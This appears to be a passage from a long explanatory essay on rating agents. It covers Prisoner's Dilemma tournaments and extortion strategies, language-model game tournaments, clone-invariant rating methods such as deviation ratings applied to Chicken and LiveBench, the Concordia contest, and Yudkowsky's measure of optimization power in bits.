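The points in a Prisoner's Dilemma are supposed to represent everything the players want, so it makes sense to rank players by total points. Some critics found this odd because football leagues don't rank teams by goals scored, but a football team wants goals in order to win matches. Ranking Prisoner's Dilemma players by wins replaces their payoffs with a different goal, finishing ahead of the partner. The contest then becomes zero-sum, and no partner can outscore a player who always defects.

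Their other, stronger criticism is that tit for tat's victory, even by points, depended on the format and the other entrants. The critics divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways, and sent each group's top scorer to a final. Tit for tat won 11% of these tournaments, while an entry by Tideman and Chieruzzi won 30% and one by Stein and Rapoport won 25%. Both of these entries cooperated with cooperative partners until the last two rounds and then defected, which beat tit for tat by about 600 to 595. Tit for tat had finished ahead of them in the original tournament largely because it did better against the programs that came 9th and 10th.

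*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that tit for tat won again in a larger tournament, whose 62 entrants knew the earlier results. This is decent evidence that it does well among strategies written by people who have studied the game. The result may not extend to other conditions, since *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* reports that winners cooperate much less in tournaments where moves sometimes flip by accident.

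### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that let one player enforce a fixed, unequal split of the gains in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player's gain is their average score above the 1 point a round that always defecting guarantees. A player who uses one of these strategies with an extortion factor of 3 ensures that her gain is three times her opponent's, whatever he does. For three decades before this, many readers had taken Axelrod's tournaments to show that fair play does well in this game.

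She needs to remember only the previous round:

| Previous round | Her points | His points | (Hers − 1) − 3 × (his − 1) | Chance that she cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 3 | 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| **Only she cooperated** | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| **Only he cooperated** | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| **Both defected** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson derived such strategies with determinants, but there is a shorter explanation of why this one works. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, each entry in the last column is her last move plus the fourth-column entry divided by 26. The fourth-column entry divided by 26 is therefore the expected change from her last move to her next. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because her rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The fourth column must then average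 zero too, which means her gain is three times his.

The opponent can raise his score only by raising hers three times as fast. If he always cooperates, he gets 1.91 points a round and she gets 3.73, which is more than the 3 she would get from mutual cooperation. If he always defects, both get 1. A longer memory doesn't help him, because Press and Dyson proved that any strategy using more history produces the same scores against her as some strategy using only the previous round. Tit for tat belongs to the same family of strategies, but with a factor of 1 instead of 3.

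Extortion is a form of commitment. Press and Dyson imagined the extortioner setting her strategy and going to lunch, which leaves her opponent no way to influence it. If she is still paying attention, he can refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms. And if both players are extortioners with a factor of 3, each player's gain must be three times the other's, so both gains must be zero. The mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak made this point in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online discussion of the paper. Press was more hopeful. A related strategy can fix the opponent's score anywhere between 1 and 3, so he suggested that two players who both understood this could agree to set each other's scores to 3 and lower them to punish cheating.

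Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin entered some of these strategies in a rerun of Axelrod's tournament with 19 competitors. Extort-2, an extortioner with a factor of 2, won many matches but scored poorly, while ZD-GTFT-2, a related, more generous strategy that forgives some defections, won few matches but scored well. Dyson called this an extreme reversal of roles in the discussion of his paper with Press. The Axelrod software library's *Overview of past Tournaments* notes that the published description of the rerun leaves some strategies unclear, so anyone repeating it has to guess at details.

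Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reproduced the rerun and then held a tournament with 204 strategies. The contrast was just as sharp:

| Strategy | Rank by score | Points per round | Matches won | Rounds in which both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2** | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% |
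| **ZD-GTFT-2** | 31 | 2.72 | 0% | 8% |
| **Tit for tat** | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% |
| **Extort-2** | 200 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% |
| **Always defect** | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% |

Extort-2 usually beat its opponent, but it spent about two thirds of its rounds in mutual defection. The top scorers came from automated searches for strategies that earn the most points. They cooperated with other strong strategies and extorted some of the weak ones, so the ability to exploit an opponent helped strategies that could tell when to use it.

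How well extortion does against people depends on how they respond. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched volunteers with either an extortionate or a generous opponent. The extortioners outscored every human they met but scored lower than the generous players, because people refused to cooperate fully with extortioners even though this lowered their own scores. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite ranking in longer games where people knew they were playing a computer. After some learning, they cooperated about as often with extortioners as with generous players, and more than half of the extortioners averaged above the mutual-cooperation score. The two results are compatible if people resist extortion mainly when they think resisting might change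 the other player's behaviour, or if they mind being cheated by a person more than by a machine.

### Tournaments between language models

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments in which language models played with Axelrod's payoffs. Most began with two copies each of ten standard strategies and two language models, for a total of 24 players. In each of five phases, everyone played everyone else, and strategies with above-average scores then gained copies at the expense of the rest. The researchers told the models to maximize their total score and gave them the probability that a match would end after each round.

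The better strategy depends on how likely each round is to be the last. Suppose the partner cooperates until the player defects, then defects in every later round. If each round has a 25% chance of being the last, always cooperating earns 12 points on average and always defecting earns 8. At 75%, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 5.33. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash adapted to the difference, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did not.

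| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini: cooperation | GPT-4o mini: cooperation | Gemini: final copies | GPT-4o mini: final copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| **25%** | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| **75%** | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

In the shortest matches, GPT-4o mini died out after two phases, although its average score was almost the same as Gemini's (2.171 points per move against 2.207). Payne and Alloui-Cros explain that a strategy had to beat the population's average in each phase to survive, which Gemini did and GPT-4o mini did not. The overall averages probably also overstate how well GPT-4o mini did, because it played only while there were still cooperators to meet. By the fourth phase, the only strategies left were Gemini and a version of tit for tat that opens with a defection, so each player must have earned 1 point in nearly every round. Gemini took over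 the population, but the players left at the end were scoring about as low as they would if everyone defected.

The researchers ran each condition only once, so small differences, such as three copies against two, mean little. GPT-4o mini's extinction is better evidence of a strategic mistake, because the model cooperated nearly every time even though it had information that most matches would last a single round.

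Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested four newer models by having them write strategies instead of choosing each move. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which then played matches of 1,000 rounds. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive and cooperative strategies practically tied when they played each other, earning 1.08 and 1.07 points a round. But cooperative strategies earned 3.00 when they played other cooperative ones, while aggressive strategies earned 1.02 when they played other aggressive ones. Averaged over all three kinds of opponent, the cooperative strategies earned 2.32 and the aggressive ones 1.06.

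Zúñiga Bolívar also simulated populations of 12 players in which higher scorers were more likely to replace others, until only one attitude remained. When the attitudes started in equal numbers, aggressive players whose strategies were written with the plainest prompt took over in 2% to 14% of runs, depending on the model. When they started with eight of the 12 places and each move had a 10% chance of flipping by accident, they took over in 52% to 63% of runs. That is below the 67% expected if scores made no difference, so they won these runs because they started with a majority.

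*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models on 38 games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

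A player who wants only points should defect in that round, so by that standard Claude gave points away. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it doesn't reason backwards from the end of the game. If Claude values cooperation, it got what it wanted, but if it failed to reason backwards, it made an error. The score is the same either way, so points alone don't show whether a player is weak or has other goals.

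### Games with no winner

In a game of pure coordination, the players' payoffs are identical. For example, two friends who lose each other in a city and can't phone might each get 1 if they go to the same place and 0 if they don't. They always tie, so a win rate that excludes ties is undefined. Counting a tie as half a win gives everybody a 50% win rate and the same Elo rating, including pairs who never find each other.

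Average payoffs separate good pairs from bad ones, but they don't rank the people in a pair. Suppose half the residents of a town always wait for a partner at the station and the other half always wait at the market. Each resident does perfectly with one half of the town and fails with the other. Someone who can guess which kind of partner she has will do well with both, so coordination is a skill, but measuring it requires a variety of partners. People who can't communicate often pick an option that stands out to both, which *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* describes as one of Schelling's best-known ideas. What stands out depends on shared background, so a very able stranger may do worse than an ordinary local.

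Players' payoffs can differ in Chicken and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but these games lack the fixed standard of a two-player zero-sum game, where every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff. Chicken's equilibria are worth 4, 2.67 and 2 to the row driver, and if each driver follows their preferred equilibrium, both go straight and crash. Chicken therefore has no single value from which to measure a strategy's exploitability.

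Each player can still guarantee a minimum score by choosing the strategy with the best worst case. In Chicken the guarantee is 2, from swerving, and in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1 point a round, from always defecting. But a ranking based on this guarantee would place always defecting at least as high as every other strategy, including the 202 that outscored it in Knight and colleagues' tournament. The guarantee is what a player can secure against an opponent trying to minimize the player's score, and most opponents in a general-sum game can gain more by doing something else.

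Having several equilibria also makes it hard to compare groups. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that is likely enough to continue, everyone defecting forever is an equilibrium that earns each player 1 point a round. Everyone cooperating until someone defects is also an equilibrium, and it earns each player 3. Everyone prefers the second, but a player who cooperates alone among permanent defectors only loses points. A group of very capable agents stuck in the first equilibrium will earn a third as much as a mediocre group in the second. Ratings based on equilibria therefore need a rule for choosing among them, and different rules can produce different rankings.

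## Rating methods for games with any payoffs

Rating methods for general-sum games start from a table of each player's payoffs for every combination of strategies. A strategy can be a single move, such as swerving, or a whole agent, such as a chess program or a language model. The rating describes how a strategy compares with the others in the table. Adding another strategy can change the rating even if the agent plays exactly as before, so the rating doesn't measure the agent's strength outside the table.

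Chicken is a convenient test case because it has only two strategies and the main methods disagree about which is better. These are the payoffs again:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Straight** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

### The uniform average and Nash averaging

The uniform average is a strategy's mean payoff when every combination of the other players' strategies is equally likely. Swerving averages 2.5 and going straight averages 2, so swerving ranks first. The method works for any number of players and any payoffs, but clones distort it, as they distort Elo. If the other driver's single entry for swerving is split into swerving left, swerving right and braking, all with the same payoffs, swerving averages 2.75 and going straight averages 3. The ranking reverses even though the drivers' real options are the same.

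Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed for two-player zero-sum games, solves this problem. It first converts each win rate *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so 90% becomes 2.2 and 50% becomes 0. Two imaginary players then each choose an agent from the pool, or a random mixture of agents, and each player's payoff is the expected log-odds that their choice beats the other's. This game may have several equilibria, but only one symmetric equilibrium has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads probability most evenly across the agents. An agent's rating is its average log-odds against the mixture used in that equilibrium.

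In the earlier cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 90% of the time, adding a clone of B put A 72 Elo points above B and C 72 points below B. Under Nash averaging, the equilibrium gives A and C a probability of 1/3 each, and B and its clone 1/6 each. A's rating is then 2.2/6 + 2.2/6 − 2.2/3 = 0. The others also get 0, as they would without the clone.

But small changes in results can make the ratings jump. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, A beats B comfortably, B beats C comfortably and C narrowly beats A, so all three are rated 0. If A narrowly beats C instead, A beats everyone and the equilibrium puts all its weight on A. B's rating drops to −1.5, which corresponds to winning 18% of its games against A, although B's own results have barely changed.

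Nash averaging can also rate agents on a set of tasks, by having one player pick an agent and the other pick a task on which the agent will score badly. In a test with 20 agents and 54 Atari games, a human player tied with the best programs of the time. But the task player will choose the hardest tasks, and if every agent failed at one task, they would all tie. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects that the method may judge agents on only a few tasks even when plenty of data is available. Evaluators also can't give a task more weight by repeating it, because copies don't change the ratings.

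### Alpha-Rank, mass ratings and payoff ratings

Alpha-Rank, which Shayegan Omidshafiei and others published in 2019, simulates a kind of evolution instead of choosing among a game's equilibria. Each player has a current strategy and occasionally tries another, which is more likely to replace the current one if it earns more. Alpha-Rank rates a strategy by the share of time the process spends on it in the long run.

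If both drivers in Chicken start by swerving, one who tries going straight earns 4 instead of 3, so the change tends to last. Neither driver then gains by switching, so the process rarely leaves that outcome. Because the game is symmetric, each driver is the one going straight half the time, and the two strategies tie at 0.5.

A method like this gives a mass rating, which is a strategy's probability under an equilibrium or another distribution. Clones usually split this probability. In the Nash averaging example, B's probability falls from 1/3 to 1/6 when a clone of B is added, even though its Nash average stays at 0.

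In 2022 Marris and colleagues proposed the payoff rating, which is the average payoff a strategy earns on the occasions when the player uses it. If σ(*o* | *s*) is the probability that the others play *o* when this player plays *s*, then

payoff rating of *s* = Σ over *o* of σ(*o* | *s*) × *u*(*s*, *o*).

They recommended taking σ from a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws a plan at random from a known list and tells each player what to do. Before the draw, each player must either promise to follow the plan or commit to one fixed strategy. The list and its probabilities form a coarse correlated equilibrium if nobody gains on average by opting out while everyone else follows the plan. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' instructions are independent of each other.

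In Chicken, the mediator can toss a coin to decide which driver goes straight and tell the other to swerve. The drivers never crash and each averages 3, which they can't achieve by randomizing independently. Under this plan, going straight always earns 4 and swerving always earns 2, so the payoff ratings rank going straight first. Marris and colleagues found the same order in their version of Chicken, and noted that the uniform average reverses it.

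The payoff rating would mislead a driver deciding how to behave. Going straight earns 4 under the plan only because the other driver swerves on those occasions. A driver who ignored the coin and always went straight would average 2. Also, a strategy that the plan never uses has no payoff rating, because there are no occasions to average over. Marris and colleagues deal with this by relaxing the equilibrium slightly, so that every combination of strategies gets some probability.

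### Voting

Another approach treats each task as a voter who ranks the agents by their scores, and combines the rankings with a voting rule. Copeland's method counts how many other agents an agent beats on a majority of tasks, with half a point for a tie. Ranked pairs accepts these majority results in order from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would create a cycle. Iterative maximal lotteries are closer to Nash averaging. Two imaginary players each choose an agent, and a player's payoff is the number of tasks on which their agent scores higher minus the number on which it scores lower. The agents in the equilibrium go to the top of the ranking, and the procedure repeats with the rest.

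Voting needs no common scale for the tasks. One task can be scored in points and another in seconds, because changing the units doesn't change either ranking. The disadvantage is that the size of a difference doesn't count. If A outscores B by one point on two tasks and B outscores A by 50 points on a third, A wins the vote two to one.

How to treat repeated tasks is still disputed. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* that some voting rules ignore cloned candidates, but none is meant to ignore extra votes. They consider this a weakness on a public leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena. However, if thousands of people need help with similar questions, an evaluator may want to count those questions repeatedly.

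### Deviation ratings

In 2025 Marris and colleagues introduced deviation ratings, the first clone-invariant ratings for any number of players and any payoffs. A strategy's rating is the amount a player would gain by opting out of the mediator's plan and always using that strategy. If σ(*a*) is the probability that the plan is *a*, the deviation gain is

gain from *s* = Σ over *a* of σ(*a*) × [*u*(*s*, the others' part of *a*) − *u*(*a*)].

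In equilibrium no gain is above zero, so a rating of 0 is the best possible, and a rating of −2 means that switching to the strategy would cost the player 2 on average. The method chooses the plan that makes opting out as unattractive as possible:

1. Find the probabilities that make the largest deviation gain, over all players and strategies, as small as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the strategies that prevent this largest gain from going any lower.
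3. Keep those gains fixed and minimize the largest gain among the remaining strategies.
4. Repeat until every strategy has a rating.

Each round is a linear program, which minimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. Standard software solves linear programs quickly. Every round settles at least one strategy, so there are at most as many rounds as strategies.

Chicken has four possible plans. The table shows how much the row driver's payoff changes if she ignores the plan.

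| Plan | Probability | Change if she always swerves | Change if she always goes straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both swerve** | *w* | 0 | +1 |
| **Only she goes straight** | *x* | −1 | 0 |
| **Only he goes straight** | *y* | 0 | −2 |
| **Both go straight** | *z* | +2 | 0 |

Her gains are therefore 2*z* − *x* from always swerving and *w* − 2*y* from always going straight. His are 2*z* − *y* and *w* − 2*x*. Since *x* and *y* can't both exceed 1/2, at least one of the two gains from swerving must be −0.5 or higher. The first linear program reaches −0.5 only at *x* = *y* = 1/2, which is the coin toss, so swerving is rated −0.5 for both drivers. No other plan keeps those gains at −0.5, so the second program must also use the coin toss, which gives going straight a rating of −1.

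| Method | Swerve | Straight | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniform average** | 2.5 | 2 | Swerve |
| **Alpha-Rank** | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| **Payoff rating** | 2 | 4 | Straight |
| **Deviation rating** | −0.5 | −1 | Swerve |

The payoff and deviation ratings rank the strategies in opposite orders here, even though they use the same plan and payoffs. The payoff rating measures what a strategy earns when the plan calls for it, while the deviation rating measures how much a player would lose by always using it.

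### What Marris and colleagues proved

Deviation ratings always exist, because every finite game has a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. They are also unique, because they come from the minimum value of a linear program, which is the same even when several solutions achieve it. Computing the ratings therefore doesn't require deciding which equilibrium is the right one.

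The ratings preserve dominance. If one strategy pays at least as much as another whatever the other players do, switching to it gains at least as much under any plan, so its rating can't be lower. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, defecting is rated 0 and cooperating is rated −1.

Offset invariance means that the ratings stay the same if a player receives a bonus that depends only on what the others do. Suppose the column driver gets 10 extra points whenever the row driver swerves. His own choice of strategy doesn't affect the bonus, so it cancels out of every deviation gain. A constant bonus also cancels, so the arbitrary zero point of a utility function doesn't affect the ratings.

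To see why the ratings are clone-invariant, suppose going straight appears twice on a driver's list. The copy adds a constraint identical to one already in the linear program. The plan can divide probability between the original and the copy in any way without changing which deviation gains are possible. The ratings are then −0.5 for swerving and −1 for each version of going straight.

Outside zero-sum games, duplicating a strategy can change the ratings given by the most evenly spread Nash equilibrium. Liu and colleagues show this with a version of Chicken in which a crash gives each driver a payoff of −12. Without duplicates, the most even equilibrium is the symmetric one, where each driver swerves with probability 11/12 and both strategies are worth −1/12. When going straight is listed twice, the most even equilibria are the two in which one driver always swerves and the other always goes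 straight. The ratings of swerving and going straight are then −1 and −12 for the driver who swerves, and 0 and 1 for the other driver. To fix this, Liu and colleagues use a measure of evenness that counts similar strategies as nearly one strategy.

### Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten

The ratings can change when one player's unit of utility changes, as a calculation with Chicken shows. Marris and colleagues did not claim otherwise. If the row driver's payoffs are ten times as large, she makes the same choices as before, but her deviation gains become 20*z* − 10*x* and 10*w* − 20*y*. Her losses from opting out are now so large that only the column driver's gains, 2*z* − *y* and *w* − 2*x*, limit the first linear program. The larger of these two gains is lowest when *y* = 2/3 and *x* = 1/3, so the column driver now gets to go straight twice as often as the row driver.

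| | Original rating | Rating after multiplying the row driver's payoffs by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row driver: swerve** | −0.5 | −3.33 |
| **Row driver: straight** | −1 | −13.33 |
| **Column driver: swerve** | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| **Column driver: straight** | −1 | −0.67 |

If nothing but the unit had changed, the row driver's ratings would be −5 and −10, and the column driver's would be the same as before. Instead, the column driver's two strategies now tie, even though his payoffs and preferences are unchanged. This happens because the method's first step looks for the largest gain over all players at once, and so compares one player's utility with another's. The payoff ratings happen to pass this test, since each driver still earns twice as much when the plan assigns them to go straight.

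Symmetric games avoid the problem because every player has the same strategies and would get the same payoffs in another player's place. To keep the game symmetric, a change to one player's unit must be applied to all the players. All the deviation gains then scale by the same factor, so the optimal plans and the order of the ratings stay the same. In other games, the ratings depend on a prior decision about how to compare the players' units.

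### Language models in a three-player game

Elo treats Chatbot Arena as a series of contests between two models and averages over whatever prompts people submit. Marris and colleagues argue that it is more naturally a three-player game, in which two players each choose a model and the third chooses a prompt. Each model player wants its model to give the better answer, and the prompt player gets a higher payoff when the prompt separates the two models clearly. A prompt that every model fails therefore gives the prompt player no payoff, which removes Nash averaging's bias toward the hardest tasks.

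The method needs results for every pair of models on every prompt, but Chatbot Arena compares only two models on each. Marris and colleagues therefore used August 2024 data from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Each model player's payoff was the difference between the two models' scores on the chosen task, and the task player's payoff was the size of that difference. The uniform average and Elo gave almost identical ratings. Under the deviation ratings, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Each had different strengths, with Claude doing well at generating code, for instance, and Gemini at summarizing.

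The tie means that, under the chosen plan, a model player would lose the same amount by committing to any of the four models, not that the models were equally able. Removing the coding task or adding a fifth strong model could break the tie. The symmetry argument also doesn't fully apply to these ratings, because only the two model players are symmetric. Multiplying the task player's payoffs by ten wouldn't change that player's preferences but could change the models' ratings.

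Liu and colleagues tested resistance to clones in a similar game with 17 models and 500 prompts, using Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the answers. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini did badly. After 250 copies, Gemini had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in their equilibrium ratings even after 500. Since Gemini was also the judge, its first place is weak evidence of its quality, but the test does show that the copies did not affect the equilibrium ratings.

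Marris and colleagues also tested whether selecting agents by their ratings improves the population. They started with eight random strategies for each player, and in every round replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. In Sheriff, a general-sum negotiation game, selection by deviation rating moved the population closer to equilibrium, while selection by uniform average did not. Average payoffs changed in about the same way under both methods, so a population can become harder to exploit without its members getting more of what they want.

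### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which both the scoring rule and the partners affected the agents' ranking. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for social situations simulated in text, such as haggling over fruit, organizing a strike or negotiating an alliance between two villages. Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the agents differed only in the code and instructions around it.

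The organizers designed most of the scenarios so that an agent could do well for itself only by finding opportunities for mutual gain. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority and met a few background agents. In "visitor" scenarios, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the others' habits. The submitted agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0, the worst possible result in each scenario, to 1, the best.

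The organizers ranked the agents by Elo because raw scores from different scenarios were not comparable. They also tried the three voting rules and an experimental method that treats each run of a scenario as a separate election. The top five by Elo and a baseline called rational_agent then played one another in a final. The table gives each finalist's rank among all 26 entries in the first phase and among the six in the final. An equals sign marks a tie.

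| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Separate runs | Final: Elo | Final: voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **in2ai_megamind** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= | 6 | 4 |
| **fluffyagent** | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **super_agent** | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= | 4 | 5 |
| **taehun_cgcal** | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| **loss_aversion_agent** | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4= | 3 | 3 |
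| **rational_agent** | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 16= | 5 | 6 |

The choice of rule mattered most for taehun_cgcal, which ranged from joint second to 13th in the first phase and then won the final under every rule used there. If the organizers had picked the top five by ranked pairs or by separate runs, it would not have qualified. Smith and colleagues write that this agent was never in the top five in the first phase, but in their tables it was fourth by Elo. Some of this variation is probably noise, because the first phase had only 14 scenarios and only 26 Elo points separated the top five, which means the first would outscore the fifth in about 54% of comparisons.

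The change of partners had a larger effect on in2ai_megamind. It led the first phase with an Elo rating of 1588 (111 points above the baseline) but came last in the final with 1433 (26 points below the baseline). Its designers built it to choose whichever of several "expert" personalities would best counter its opponents, while taehun_cgcal looked for common ground with the others and kept track of its own expected profit. That difference may explain the result, but the contest didn't test whether it does.

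The smaller pool in the final, which had only six agents, is unlikely to explain the fall in in2ai_megamind's Elo rating, although a change of pool alone can lower a rating. In the first phase, in2ai_megamind had a Copeland score of 25 out of 25, meaning that it beat every other entry on a majority of scenarios, so it would still have been first if any of them had been removed. In the final, it beat only two of its five rivals.

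## Measuring optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky's 2008 measure of optimization power needs only one agent, a ranking of outcomes and a baseline, whereas ratings compare an agent with other rated agents. The measure is expressed in bits and seems to apply as well to a government as to a chess program.

### The formula

Take the outcome *x* that the agent achieved, and find the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good. The agent's optimization power is

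bits = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as *x*).

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and the agent gets the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability of doing as well by chance is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. Each extra bit halves that probability, so a one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits. Yudkowsky used a logarithm because real achievements are often much less likely than that. Someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

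The logarithm also makes scores on independent tasks add. An agent that scores 2 bits on one task and 3 bits on an unrelated one has hit a joint target whose probability is 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, which is 5 bits.

When an action can lead to several outcomes, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (Matt MacDermott and a co-author, 2023) scores it by averaging the bits of those outcomes, weighted by their probability given the action. An action with an even chance of producing the best or second-best of eight outcomes therefore scores 2.5 bits.

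Under this definition, doing nothing earns a positive score on average. A random draw from eight equally likely outcomes averages 1.09 bits, because every outcome except the worst scores above 0. Alex Altair, who works on the theory of optimization, prefers to subtract the bits of the starting state from those of the final one. Moving from the fifth-best state to the second-best then scores 2 − 0.68 = 1.32 bits, staying in the same state scores 0, and moving down the ranking scores below 0.

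### Inferring what an agent wants

The formula assumes that the observer knows how the agent ranks outcomes. Suppose 30 coin flips produce a random-looking pattern. An observer could say that a mind wanted exactly that pattern and credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky argues in *Measuring Optimization Power* that a claim about what a mind wants should shorten the description of what happens. Stating the pattern as a goal takes as long as stating it as a result, so this claim doesn't shorten the description. Such a claim is useful only if the observer infers the goal from some of the evidence and then uses it to predict the rest.

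A simpler explanation can also make talk of goals unnecessary. If a coin always lands heads, there is no need to add that it wants to. Talk of goals is more useful in a case like Deep Blue's, where an observer can predict the result but not the moves.

He also treated a high score as evidence that an optimizer was at work. One commenter pointed out that this inference also requires knowing what an optimizer would probably have done, since the bits give only the probability of doing this well without one. If any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that there was none, even though chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

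### Rare, difficult and valuable results

Yudkowsky called intelligence "efficient cross-domain optimization", so he didn't intend a score on one problem to measure it. The score doesn't measure how hard the problem was either. In a comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, someone he addressed as Toby compared two tasks that each require 10 million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds nice. Many more sequences qualify, so success scores fewer bits, although a few lines of code solve the first task and nothing so simple solves the second.

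Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because a person sees the pattern without apparent effort. Someone who could only submit random sequences and hear "right" or "wrong" would find it the harder of the two. This is a fair defence of the number as a measure of rarity, but it means the number doesn't reflect how much thought a solution took. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) made the same point by comparing subtraction with finding values that make a logical formula true. An evaluator can set up the two tasks so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either, but a program that could solve every case of the second efficiently would be far more capable than a pocket calculator.

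Stuart Armstrong, who wrote that post, worried instead that the bits don't measure how good a solution is. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and he didn't think such an AI was one to fear. Another reader replied that the small gain comes from the problem itself. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. That explains why the gain is small, but someone assessing the danger still needs to know its size, which a ranking of solutions doesn't show.

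### Choosing the baseline

Yudkowsky's simplest version counts outcomes and treats them as equally likely, so the result depends on how finely someone divides them. Suppose an observer splits the best of the eight outcomes into nine variants that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of a door. There are now 16 outcomes, and ten of them are at least as good as the old second-best. If all 16 are equally likely, achieving the old second-best outcome counts as −log₂(10/16) ≈ 0.68 bits instead of 2.

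The measurement also depends on the range of possible failures. In one of Armstrong's examples, an agent wants to print the smallest number it can, and prints 0. If its printer can handle ten digits, this counts as 33 bits of optimization. With a twenty-digit printer, the same act counts as 66 bits, because the agent could have printed many more large numbers.

A baseline with real probabilities avoids the problem with splitting, because the nine variants share the original outcome's probability of 1/8 and the second-best result is worth 2 bits again. It also avoids high scores for outcomes that were going to happen anyway. Suppose someone lists a billion ways for the laws of physics to fail and ranks "physics carries on as usual" above them all. Under counting, even an inactive agent would score about 30 bits. The proper score is about 0, because physics was practically certain to carry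 on.

But these probabilities have to describe a world without the agent's efforts, which is hard to define. Abram Demski discusses the difficulty in *Meaning and Agency* (2023), using Yudkowsky's example of a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. Suppose there are ten junctions with three exits each, and only one route works. If the friend had turned at random, the chance of arriving would be 1 in 59,049, so arriving counts as 15.8 bits of optimization. But if you use your actual beliefs, and you are 95% sure that your friend will get you there, it counts as only 0.07 bits.

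To get the larger number of bits, you have to forget that your friend is competent while keeping everything else you know about the city, the car and the airport. Demski accepts that people can often do this, but doubts that there is a general procedure for it. You would first have to "draw a circle around the agent in order to selectively forget it", so you would need a way to detect agents before you could measure one. Altair replied that the operation doesn't seem strange to him. When he admires a friend's competence, he imagines what a typical person would have done and measures the difference. He also suggested comparing what happened with every course the whole system could have taken, which removes the need to identify an agent but still requires a probability for each course.

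Even if the observer could forget the robot perfectly, the way outcomes are described could still cause a problem. If an outcome is a complete state of the world, a tidy room with a robot in it can't occur in the world without the robot, so its baseline probability is zero and the robot's score is infinite. The observer must describe outcomes coarsely enough to leave the robot out, but in enough detail to keep everything that matters to the ranking.

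### Two buttons and a tidy room

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that brings about the world you most prefer and one that gives you a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but pressing the first scores far more bits. The commenter also disliked that the score depends on surroundings, since getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert.

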